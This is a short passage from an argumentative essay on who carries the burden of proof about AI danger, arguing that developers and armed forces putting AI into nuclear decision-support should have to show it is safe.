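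The point about timing is a strong objection to requiring a full plan or a complete list of causes before taking the danger seriously, but a weak excuse for not stating the stages. The critics' reply justifies asking for the stages, but it doesn't justify treating the danger as negligible until someone has supplied evidence for all of them.

Anyone who asks for costly precautions carries a burden of proof. Companies and armed forces that want to put an AI into the process that informs nuclear decisions should also have to show that it is safe, because they know more about it than outsiders do and can choose to leave it out.
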